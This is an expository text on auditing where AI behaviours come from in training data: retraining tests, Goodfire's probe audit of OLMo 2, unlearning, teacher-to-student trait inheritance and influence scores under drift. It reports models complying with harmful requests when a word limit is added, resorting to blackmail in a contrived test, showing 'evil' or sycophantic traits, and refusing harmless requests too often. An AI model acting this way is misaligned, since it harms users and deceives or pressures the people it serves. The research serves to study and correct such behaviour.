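The researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven datasets. The largest change in output from removing a single image shrank as the training set grew, whether they measured it in pixels or with a model that compares the content of images. The same happened when they removed all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. The decline persisted when they always removed one of 96 equal parts of the training set, so it wasn't just because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset.

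The ensemble could explain some of the decline. Removing an example also switches off components that learned from many other images, which probably affects the output less when all the components were trained on plenty of data and resemble one another. Dai and Gifford therefore retrained 1,280 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, each without one image. The largest change from removing an image again fell when the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 images, which supports their conclusion, though only at a small scale.

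In most cases the change in the image became small but didn't disappear. Dai and Gifford tested images of digits with only black and white pixels and found that 14 of 3,731 stayed exactly the same whichever training example they removed. They extrapolate from about 160,000 training images to as many as a billion when they claim that attribution is practically impossible for commercial image generators. Their claim also has exceptions, since large generators produce near-copies of training images around one time in a million.

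Dai and Gifford's results give strong reason not to attribute an output to a training example just because the two look alike. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture whose closest match in the training data was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones. When they removed all of Jones's paintings, the ensemble generated almost the same picture.

They suspect redundancy is the cause, because many images teach the same features and the others make up for any one that is missing. If so, the effect should also occur in language models and other systems, but they didn't test this. Redundancy would also explain how a method can have a good LDS even when no single example matters, since the LDS usually involves removing half the data at once. The second lender's four records are a mild version of the same problem. When individual effects are this small, the correct finding is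 that no single record explains the prediction, and the auditor has to trace it to a larger group, such as all the loans from one branch or all the documents from one supplier.

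## Confirming the cause of a behaviour by changing the training data

The last step of an audit is a retraining test, in which the auditor edits a chosen set of training examples, retrains the model, and measures whether one behaviour changes as predicted. This differs from the LDS check, which removes random subsets to test how well a tracing method works in general.

### The steps of a retraining test

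Suppose a lender's chatbot has begun to promise customers refunds, and the auditor suspects the letters that one branch contributed to its fine-tuning data. The test has seven steps:

1. State the suspected cause and the expected result. Here, the auditor expects fewer promises once the branch's letters are gone.
2. Define the behaviour as a number measured on held-out prompts, such as the share of answers to 200 customer questions that promise a refund. The auditor must not use these questions to find the suspect letters.
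3. Rank the training data by how strongly each example seems to support the behaviour.
4. Edit the top of the ranking by removing examples, changing their labels or rewriting their answers.
5. Retrain with the same settings from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from just before the suspect stage of training.
6. Repeat the edit and the retraining with an equal number of randomly chosen examples.
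7. Check whether the edited model has become worse at anything else.

In an invented example, the chatbot promises a refund in 40% of its answers after retraining on the full data. Removing 1,000 suspect letters lowers this to 18%, while removing 1,000 random letters lowers it only to 37%. The choice of letters therefore accounts for 19 points of the 22-point fall. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and the auditor retrains three times with each edit, the difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so 19 points is a clear effect, though a difference of 4 points could be due to chance.

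The 40% figure should also come from a retrained model rather than the deployed one, because the auditor's training run may not reproduce the original exactly.

### Goodfire's audit of OLMo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies this procedure to a fault that nobody planted. Goodfire is an interpretability company, and the model was OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 first fine-tuned the model to imitate example answers. It then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled accepted and the other rejected. With $y^+$ for the accepted answer, $y^-$ for the rejected one and $\pi_0$ for the model before this stage, the loss on a pair is

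$$l=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the accepted answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before, but only if they came with a formatting instruction. For example, both before and after DPO, the model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the prompt also set a limit of 50 words, the earlier checkpoint still always refused, but the DPO model complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Goodfire measured the behaviour on 120 such prompts from a public collection of real conversations, with 100 answers to each, and used GPT-5-mini to judge which answers were harmful.

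To rank the training data, Goodfire built a probe, a direction in the model's internal activations that stands for the behaviour. It started from 8,000 harmful requests written by another language model and kept the 150 for which only the DPO model, and only with a formatting instruction, gave a harmful answer. Let $a(x,y)$ be the activations for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, averaged over tokens. The probe $v$ is the average difference between the two checkpoints' answers, and each training pair $i$ has a difference $d_i$ of its own:

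$$v=\frac1{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\big[a(x_k,y_k^{\text{DPO}})-a(x_k,y_k^{\text{before}})\big],\qquad d_i=a(x_i,y_i^+)-a(x_i,y_i^-)$$

Each pair's score is the cosine similarity between $v$ and $d_i$. A high score means that the accepted answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the DPO model's harmful answers differ from the earlier refusals. All activations come from the checkpoint before DPO, so the differences come from the answers and not from a change in the network.

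Goodfire checked the probe by adding it to the earlier checkpoint's activations. This made the model comply with more harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, but hardly changed its answers to the same requests without one. The highest-ranked training pairs were also consistent with the suspected cause. In one, the prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected answer refused.

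Goodfire then edited the 378,000 training pairs and repeated DPO from the same checkpoint. The reductions below are relative to a model retrained on the unedited data.

| Edit | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests; slightly worse at mathematics |
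| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

Swapping a pair's labels probably reduces compliance more than removing the pair because it changes the training signal more. At the start of DPO, each pair pushes the parameters by some amount $g$. Removing the pair changes that push to 0, while swapping its labels changes it to $-g$. The swapped pairs also train the model to refuse, so not all of the extra reduction comes from undoing the original cause. The removal result is therefore clearer evidence that these pairs had made the model more compliant.

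The 84% comes from a different kind of edit. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and Goodfire removed every pair involving the four that appeared most suspicious. If the 20 models appeared equally often, this removed about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% when it removed the top 30,000. Goodfire tried four methods of ranking the models, each of which picked a different set, and the 84% is from the most successful one. That method was a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 differences separately and keeps the highest similarity. Choosing the best of four results tends to overstate the effect, so this figure isn't evidence that attributing the behaviour to source models works better than ranking pairs.

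### Costs and rival rankings

Goodfire compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One used the difference between the toxicity scores that GPT-5-mini gave the two answers in each pair. The other adapted LESS, a method based on gradient similarity, to preference pairs. The probe gave the largest reduction when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but both other methods did better at the smallest edit. An auditor who wants to find a few of the worst records to inspect by hand may therefore do better with one of those two methods.

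The probe took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU to score the whole dataset, which cost $30. The gradient method took 128 hours ($320), and the GPT-5-mini ranking cost $500. The $30 leaves out the work of building the probe. To find its 150 prompts, Goodfire generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without a formatting instruction, from two checkpoints. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers, which would cost about $2,100 at the price per answer implied by the $500 ranking. An auditor could probably manage with fewer answers, and could reuse the probe on other datasets. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity ranking didn't need them.

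None of these figures includes retraining, which Goodfire had to repeat for every edit.

The procedure so far requires the auditor to know which behaviour to look for. Goodfire also compared the behaviour differences for random prompts with those for random training pairs, and grouped the ones that matched. In one group, the model complied more often with harmful requests. Goodfire doesn't claim that grouping alone would have revealed the role of formatting instructions. In a later study of OLMo 3, which Ai2 described in September 2026, Goodfire predicted behaviour changes before the full training run. It again traced part of a rise in harmful compliance to pairs whose accepted answer encouraged compliance.

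### Testing the sources of social reasoning by unlearning

Many organisations can afford to repeat preference training, but usually not the pretraining of a large language model. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute. The auditor trains the finished model further to raise its loss on chosen documents, while trying to preserve its other abilities, then measures which abilities have declined. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) used unlearning to compare the influence of whole training datasets. It also tested the reverse, unlearning the test data and measuring how the model's performance on each training dataset changed. The reverse method scales better but is more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

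In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to check their tracing of OLMo 3 7B's abilities to its pretraining data. They sampled 5.68 million documents from a pretraining corpus of about 1.26 billion unique documents. An automatic classifier had sorted the corpus by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 categories, such as customer-support documents about literature. The researchers used TrackStar, the compressed gradient method described earlier, to score each sampled document's influence on four sets of multiple-choice questions, then averaged the scores within each category.

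The profile for SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations, had a correlation of at most 0.22 with the profiles for science reasoning, scientific knowledge and social-science knowledge. Those three correlated with one another at 0.76 or more. Literature in the customer-support format was the category with the most positive influence on SocialIQA. Its average score was 16 standard deviations above the mean of all categories for SocialIQA, but below the mean for the other three tests.

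For each topic, Matlin and colleagues then had one copy of the model unlearn the documents with the highest influence on a test and another copy unlearn random documents from the same topic. Using the same topic for both matters, because otherwise a drop could merely show that SocialIQA needs literature in general. They repeated this for 24 topics with three random seeds each. The project page for the published version, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the extra loss of accuracy from unlearning the influential documents:

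| Test | Median extra loss, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social reasoning) | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM (scientific knowledge) | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences (social-science knowledge) | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only the SocialIQA result clearly supports the trace. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the supposedly influential ones. Matlin and colleagues call the validation partial for this reason. They also note that it supports the influence of whole regions of the corpus, but doesn't identify which individual documents matter or how they shape the model. They have so far tested only one model and its corpus, and the sample covers less than 0.5% of the documents.

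Unlearning also doesn't show how the model would have turned out without the documents. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) presents the experiment as a test of whether deleting the influential data would make the model worse. But a model never trained on those documents might have learned the same skill from others, just as the artwork generator in the previous section didn't need Thomas Jones.

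There is some circularity in the test as well. If a small unlearning step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on document $i$, the loss on query $q$ changes by about

$$\eta\,\nabla l_q^\top\nabla l_i$$

This is the gradient similarity between the document and the query. TrackStar's scores are a corrected version of the same quantity, so unlearning the highest-scoring documents should do the most damage. The match is only approximate, because Matlin and colleagues took the query gradients from the instruction-tuned model but unlearned the documents from the base model. The ARC-Challenge result also shows that a positive outcome isn't guaranteed. Even so, a drop after unlearning is weaker evidence than a drop after retraining without the documents.

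### Behaviours that survive removal

An auditor may need more than a good ranking of the training data. In experiments other than Goodfire's audit, removing the top-ranked data has made little difference. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, July 2026) studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid, in a small-scale version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee ranked about 25,000 training documents with EK-FAC, probes, an activation method based on Goodfire's, and a language-model judge. Removing the top 10% or 25% and retraining generally reduced the behaviours no more than removing random documents did, except for refusal of harmful requests.

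Removing 10% of the documents didn't make the model use the phrase "your feelings are valid" less often, which is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the documents combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

Rosser and Lee checked their methods on a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the risky advice causes emergent misalignment, meaning the model also misbehaves on unrelated questions. They then tried several ways of removing 6,000 examples from the mix.

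| Ranking method | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

So most of the methods can find the cause when it lies in a distinct set of documents. The table also shows why an auditor should retrain instead of just counting the bad examples a method finds. EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad advice than the activation method, but the model retrained after the EK-FAC edit gave twice as many misaligned answers.

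Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had most of the seven behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant-like character that almost any fine-tuning data can bring out. When they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, most of the behaviours still appeared, some less strongly, but refusal didn't increase. Adding the top-ranked refusal documents to the coding data then made the model refuse, which is good evidence that training on those documents causes refusal.

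A behaviour can disappear because a training run failed, which is why the check for side effects matters. In one run, removing the documents that a probe had ranked highest seemed to stop the model from mentioning ethical frameworks, but the run had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant. On every other behaviour, the model scored as it had before fine-tuning.

Rosser and Lee trained only small added matrices on 1% of the fine-tuning data, and their model gave a usable assistant's answer only about half the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's published version. Full training might make some of the behaviours easier to remove. Goodfire's case also differs in kind, because the behaviour was a narrow change that appeared during one stage and that the training pairs explicitly rewarded. Refusal, the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could remove, is closely related to the one that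 Goodfire studied.

### Replacing the teacher's answers

Much fine-tuning data now consists of answers written by another model, called the teacher. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) describes experiments in which the choice of teacher mattered more than the presence of suspicious prompts. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of OLMo's prompts, changing only the teacher. They then measured three traits of the resulting model: expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

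The student model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when it was trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both traits largely disappeared when it was trained on OLMo's original answers, which came from two other models. They were also much weaker with answers from two further models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Negative emotion fell when the researchers changed the prompts, but changing which model wrote the answers made little difference.

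The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one teacher's answer mentioned a date. The table shows the results of treating these cases differently from the rest.

| Answers in the 734 cases with dates | Answers in the other cases | Does the student doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| OLMo's original data | Gemini | No |
| Dropped, along with the prompts | Gemini | Yes |
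| Gemini | OLMo's original data | Yes |

Replacing the answers in the 734 cases removed the trait, and using Gemini's answers in those cases alone was enough to produce it. Dropping the cases did not remove the trait, so an auditor who tried only that would wrongly conclude that they were irrelevant. Dropping them probably fails because it leaves the student with no examples of how to deal with dates, so it generalises from thousands of other Gemini answers. Replacing the answers instead gives it 734 examples of a different response.

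The same was true of 540 role-play cases for blackmail. But almost every other set of prompts that the Google DeepMind researchers tried also affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers to 89 prompts about refusals, less than 1% of the data, raised the blackmail rate. The role-play examples can therefore be enough to produce the trait without being its only source. The researchers don't know which features of the answers transmit the trait. They consider seven explanations, including mild examples that filters miss and a general character that the student infers from the teacher's answers.

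Such inheritance also occurs with open models. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy trained a student model on answers written by a teacher with a known trait. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda summarise the result in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), writing that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship can all pass from teacher to student, even after the researcher filters out documents that obviously show the trait. They add that simple methods such as a language-model judge can work well when the documents visibly display the behaviour, but that the task becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

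Rosser and colleagues used an existing pair of datasets with a known hidden cause, one from a teacher model with a planted trait and one from a clean teacher. Their method, GradDiff, can identify the planted trait without a description of it. That would help with the first step of a retraining test, since an auditor who doesn't know the trait can't ask a judge to look for it. But a real audit is harder because a clean version of the same data seldom exists.

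### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

The teacher experiments changed answers in whole categories of prompts. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores can be used to find individual examples worth changing, and which kind of change works best. They mainly studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or contains a false premise. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and usually edited 2.5% of the data. Each time, they retrained from the same base model with the examples in the same order, and made the same edit to random examples for comparison.

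Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce the expected pattern either. Rewriting the answers in those examples worked much better. The models abstained more often when the new answers abstained and less often when the new answers attempted a reply. Both effects were larger than with random examples. Most of the increase in abstention was on unanswerable questions and questions with false premises, the two types the researchers had used to rank the data, so the models hadn't simply started refusing everything.

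Luo and colleagues tracked the behaviour throughout training, because some effects appeared early and then faded while others kept growing. An auditor who tests only one checkpoint could therefore get a misleading result.

They repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests on OLMo 2 7B. In the table, "influence" means the examples that EK-FAC predicted would most support refusal. WJB-Harmful and HarmBench test whether the model resists harmful requests, and XSTest is meant to detect refusals of harmless ones. Higher scores are better on all three.

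| Edit | Examples chosen by | WJB-Harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Delete | Influence | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Delete | Chance | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Double the weight | Influence | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Double the weight | Chance | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Rewrite to refuse | Influence | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite to refuse | Chance | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
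| Rewrite to comply | Influence | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite to comply | Chance | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Deleting the training examples that supposedly supported refusal weakened refusal less than deleting random examples did. Doubling the weight of the supposedly supportive examples made refusal slightly weaker instead of stronger. Rewriting them as refusals raised both safety scores, though the gain on HarmBench was small.

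The last two rows show that much of an effect can come from the new answers themselves. On WJB-Harmful, rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the influential ones. Without the random comparison, an auditor would have attributed nearly all of that fall to the ranking.

Luo and colleagues interpret the halved XSTest score as a sign that the safer model refuses too many harmless requests. The evidence is mixed, because the score fell just as far when they rewrote the answers to comply, and the safer model improved on another benchmark, WJB-Benign. An auditor should read a sample of the answers before deciding what such a score means.

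The large effect of rewriting doesn't prove that the original answers caused the behaviour. Deleting an example removes its old gradient, while rewriting it also adds a new one. A lender could teach its chatbot to refuse refunds by rewriting letters that had never affected its promises. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction, using influence scores only to decide where to intervene and not treating the result of rewriting as a test of the effect the scores predict. This hardly matters to an owner who only wants to repair the model, but an auditor who has to say where the behaviour came from also needs a removal test.

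### When a behaviour has several causes

If removing the top-ranked examples reduces a behaviour clearly more than removing random ones, those examples contributed to it, given the rest of the data and the way the model was trained. Other examples may have contributed just as much. Suppose letters from branches A and B promise refunds. The chatbot might learn to promise refunds from either branch's letters alone, or it might need both, for instance because each branch writes about only half of the situations customers ask about.

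| Letters in the training data | Either branch is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Promises refunds | Promises refunds |
| A only | Promises refunds | Doesn't |
| B only | Promises refunds | Doesn't |
| Neither | Doesn't | Doesn't |

If either branch's letters are enough to produce the behaviour, removing A's letters changes nothing, although they could have caused it by themselves. If both branches' letters are needed, removing A's ends the behaviour completely, although B's were just as important. The auditor can tell the two cases apart by removing each set separately and then both together. Adding a suspect set to data that don't produce the behaviour, as Rosser and Lee did with the refusal documents, shows whether that set is enough to cause it in that setting.

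Real results usually lie between these extremes. When Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, 37% of the harmful answers remained. These remaining answers could come from pairs lower in the ranking, from pairs that the probe can't recognise, or from something the model learned before DPO.

A failed removal has even more possible explanations, and each calls for a different follow-up:

| Possible reason for the failure | Follow-up |
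|---|---|
| The ranking missed the relevant examples | Try the same method on a behaviour with a known cause |
| Enough similar examples remained | Remove more, or replace the answers |
| The model learned the behaviour at an earlier stage | Measure it before the suspect stage, or train on unrelated data |
| The effect was too small to detect | Use more prompts and more training runs |

If checkpoints from each training stage exist, auditors should measure the behaviour at each one before changing any data, because this takes no retraining and can rule out whole datasets. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not to later stages such as reinforcement learning. For such a trait, an auditor who edited only the reinforcement-learning data would probably find no effect,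 however good the ranking was. Comparing checkpoints can still mislead, because a model may seem to lack a behaviour only because it didn't answer the question. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 gave a usable answer as an assistant in only about 15% of Rosser and Lee's tests.

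## What training-data influence can and cannot show after the data change

An influence score describes how one training example affects the model's behavior on one query, for one set of parameters. Drift changes which queries matter, and an update changes the parameters. Which of last year's scores still hold therefore depends on whether the inputs, the correct answers, or the parameters have changed.

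| What has changed since the trace | Influence on a prediction | Influence on a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Holds for the old cases; new cases need new scores | Holds for the old cases, but their average may not describe the new ones |
| Correct answers | Holds | Needs the new labels, and its sign can reverse |
| Model parameters | Needs a new trace | Needs a new trace |

### New inputs, same model

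While a model is frozen, only the query's gradient in the influence formula varies between cases. The score for an old loan's influence on one applicant's predicted risk is as accurate today as it was last year. For each new applicant, the auditor computes one new gradient and multiplies it by the stored values of $H^{-1}\nabla l_i$.

However, scores averaged over a population can become outdated when the population changes. The first lender's exceptional record, from the first section, adds 800 euros to the predicted loss for each missed payment. If applicants have missed an average of 0.05 payments, the record raises the average prediction by 40 euros. If a downturn increases that average to 0.5, it raises the average prediction by 400 euros.

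A shift in the inputs can also turn a harmful example into a helpful one. In the three-point regression, the slope is 1.643 with the point (3,6) and 1 without it. Including the point raises the prediction from 2 to 3.29 at $x=2$ and from 10 to 16.43 at $x=10$, an increase five times as large. Whether the increase helps or harms depends on the correct answers. The table uses half the squared error as the loss.

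| Live case | Correct answer | Loss with (3,6) | Loss without it | Effect of the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=2$ | 2 | 0.83 | 0 | Harmful |
| $x=3$ | 6 | 0.57 | 4.50 | Helpful |
| $x=2$ | 4 | 0.26 | 2.00 | Helpful |

Suppose the live data contain only the cases in the first two rows. The point raises the average loss if fewer than about 17% of cases are at $x=3$, and lowers it if more are. A covariate shift alone can therefore change whether the point raises or lowers the average loss, even though every correct answer stays the same.

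### New correct answers, same model

The first and third rows of the table differ only in the correct answer, which changes from 2 to 4. The predictions with and without (3,6) stay the same, but the point goes from harmful to helpful. Whether a training example is harmful therefore depends on the test distribution, and an auditor who calls an example harmful should say which distribution they mean.

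For a single case, the auditor can update the scores without tracing again. The gradient of the loss is the prediction error times the gradient of the prediction:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac12\big(f_\theta(x)-y\big)^2=\big(f_\theta(x)-y\big)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$$

A new label changes only the error, so it multiplies every training example's score by the same number. This also holds for a yes-or-no model with the usual logistic loss, where the error is the predicted probability minus the outcome and the gradient is taken of the log-odds. For a borrower with a predicted risk of 4%, the error is 0.04 after repayment and −0.96 after default. Every old loan's score is therefore 24 times as large after default as after repayment, with the opposite sign.

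A lender can reasonably store each training loan's influence on the predicted log-odds and multiply it by the prediction error once the outcome is known. This shortcut doesn't work for a language model because each possible next token has its own gradient. Until new labels arrive, neither influence scores nor feature attributions can reveal a concept shift.

The influence formula can also misjudge when a training example switches from harmful to helpful. Suppose half of the cases at $x=2$ have the correct answer 2 and half have 4. The best slope for these cases is 1.5, slightly below the current 1.643, so the formula classifies (3,6) as harmful because giving it a little less weight would help. But deleting it lowers the slope to 1 and raises the average loss from 0.54 to 1.00. As the share of cases with the answer 4 rises, the formula's score changes sign at 64%, but the true effect of deletion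 changes sign at 32%. When a score is close to zero, an auditor should retrain without the example before deciding whether to remove it.

### Tracing a concept instead of one answer

Drift in a chatbot's inputs often means that users ask for the same thing in new words. A query based on one answer to one prompt may then be too narrow. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer's log-probability with the strength of a concept in the model's activations. If $a(x;\theta)$ is the activation vector at one layer and $v$ is a probe for the concept, the query is

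$$q(\theta)=v^\top a(x;\theta)$$

The influence formula needs two gradients. Let $J_x$ contain the derivatives of the activations for test input $x$ with respect to the parameters, and $J_i$ the same derivatives for training example $i$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its own activations. By the chain rule, and leaving out the constant $1/n$, the influence is

$$-\,v^\top J_x\,H^{-1}J_i^\top g_i$$

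This takes as much computation as an ordinary influence function. Two assumptions greatly reduce the computation. The first replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves $-v^\top M g_i$ with $M=J_xJ_i^\top$. The second also replaces $M$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $-v^\top g_i$. This assumes that activations on the training and test inputs depend on the parameters in the same way, so training changes both sets of activations identically.

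The vector $-g_i$ is the direction in which training on the example pushes its activations. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between the activations for the training answer $y_i$ and those for the answer $y'_i$ that the model would have given itself:

$$v^\top\big[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y'_i)\big]$$

This score is called Projection Difference. The last step is a plausible but unproven substitution. Vector Filter simplifies the score further by leaving out the model's own answer, so it can give a high score to an example that would teach the model nothing new.

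In a single linear layer, $a=Wx$, $M$ is the identity matrix multiplied by $x^\top x_i$, the similarity of the two inputs. The second assumption ignores this similarity. Suppose training on a piece of bad medical advice pushes the activations 2 units towards the concept, and training on a wrong sum pushes them 3 units. If their similarities to the test prompt are 0.9 and 0.1, their influences are 1.8 and 0.3, but the scores that leave out similarity are 2 and 3, which wrongly rank the sum above the medical advice. If every training example were equally unlike the test prompt, the order would be unaffected.

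Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, which contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The other half of each dataset was harmless. They then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a language model judge how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were.

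Concept Influence controlled the "evil" trait in Qwen better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. Training on all of the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on only the small subset of highest-scoring examples gave about 10.

The shortcuts beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and medical advice, which resemble the test questions. On the mathematics problems, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than the influence-based methods. Kowal and colleagues plot this decline but don't quantify it. When the trait was sycophancy, however, Projection Difference beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset.

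| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |
| Projection Difference | 142 s |
| Vector Filter | 57 s |

The times for the first two methods exclude fitting the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues recommend the gradient methods when the fine-tuning data and the test questions differ a lot, and the scores that need little compute when they are similar. They make this recommendation in their summary for FAR.AI, the research organisation where several of them work.

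The low-compute scores worked well on real conversations. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked as safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8.

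The shortcuts become less reliable as live prompts move away from the training data. A score computed when users asked about medicine may be a poor guide once they ask about something else. The probe is also specific to one model's activations, so the auditor has to check it again after a model update.

### What an update does to old scores

An update can change an old example's influence even if the example stays in the training data. Suppose the lender adds one point to the three-point regression and refits the line:

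| Point added | New slope | Slope without (3,6) | Effect of (3,6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| (4,4) | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| A second (3,6) | 1.78 | 1.64 | 0.14 |

The duplicate reduces the effect most because the model learns the same thing from it. The last row shows the effect of deleting only one of the two copies.

In this regression the order of the points doesn't matter, because training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. Large language models often see each example only once, so the order can matter. Suppose the lender starts from a slope of 0, uses a learning rate of 0.1 and takes one step for each point. If (3,6) comes first, it raises the slope by 1.8, but the steps for (1,1) and (2,2) shrink that increase to $1.8\times0.9\times0.6\approx0.97$. If it comes last, it raises the final slope by 1.39.

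Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate the effect of removing an example from the particular step at which the model saw it. Their method gives each example a vector $e_i$, which depends on the examples that came later. For an example used at step $s$,

$$e_i=\eta_s\Big[\nabla l_i(\theta_s)-\sum_{t>s}\sum_{z\in B_t}\big(\nabla l_z(\theta_t)^\top\nabla l_i(\theta_s)\big)\,e_z\Big]$$

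where $\eta_s$ is the learning rate and $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. The dot product of $e_i$ with the gradient of a test loss estimates how much that loss would rise without the example. The sum subtracts what later examples would have taught anyway, so an early text on quantum computing loses influence if many similar texts follow it.

When Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia-410M, a small open language model, they found that examples from the start of training had a large influence on the final model, examples from a long middle period had little, and influence then rose steadily towards the end. They tested this by selecting training data carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000, which worked almost as well as doing so throughout. But the formula assumes plain gradient descent, and they compared its estimates with the effect of actually removing examples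 only on a small network trained on handwritten digits.

An example's influence can change sign during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the properties of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" improved its answers for "sparrow". Later, while it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made those answers worse. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern. They also found sign changes in Pythia models, in the influence between opening and closing brackets and similar symbols. A method that adds up an example's effects over the whole run can therefore report a score near zero for an example that had large but opposite effects at two stages.

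### Which findings survive retraining

Long training runs also make the scores unreliable. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then checked MAGIC's scores by retraining on subsets. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores overflowed, and after the overflow was fixed, the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the typical LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99.

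Even the accurate scores didn't carry over to other runs. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between the old and new scores of the same blocks of text was at most 0.09. Patterns across whole categories did carry over. In every run, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up more than twice their normal share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

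A category of training data can contain many harmful blocks and still be essential. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples partway through training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of randomly chosen data. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so part of the drop may come from losing examples of the format rather than of the arithmetic.

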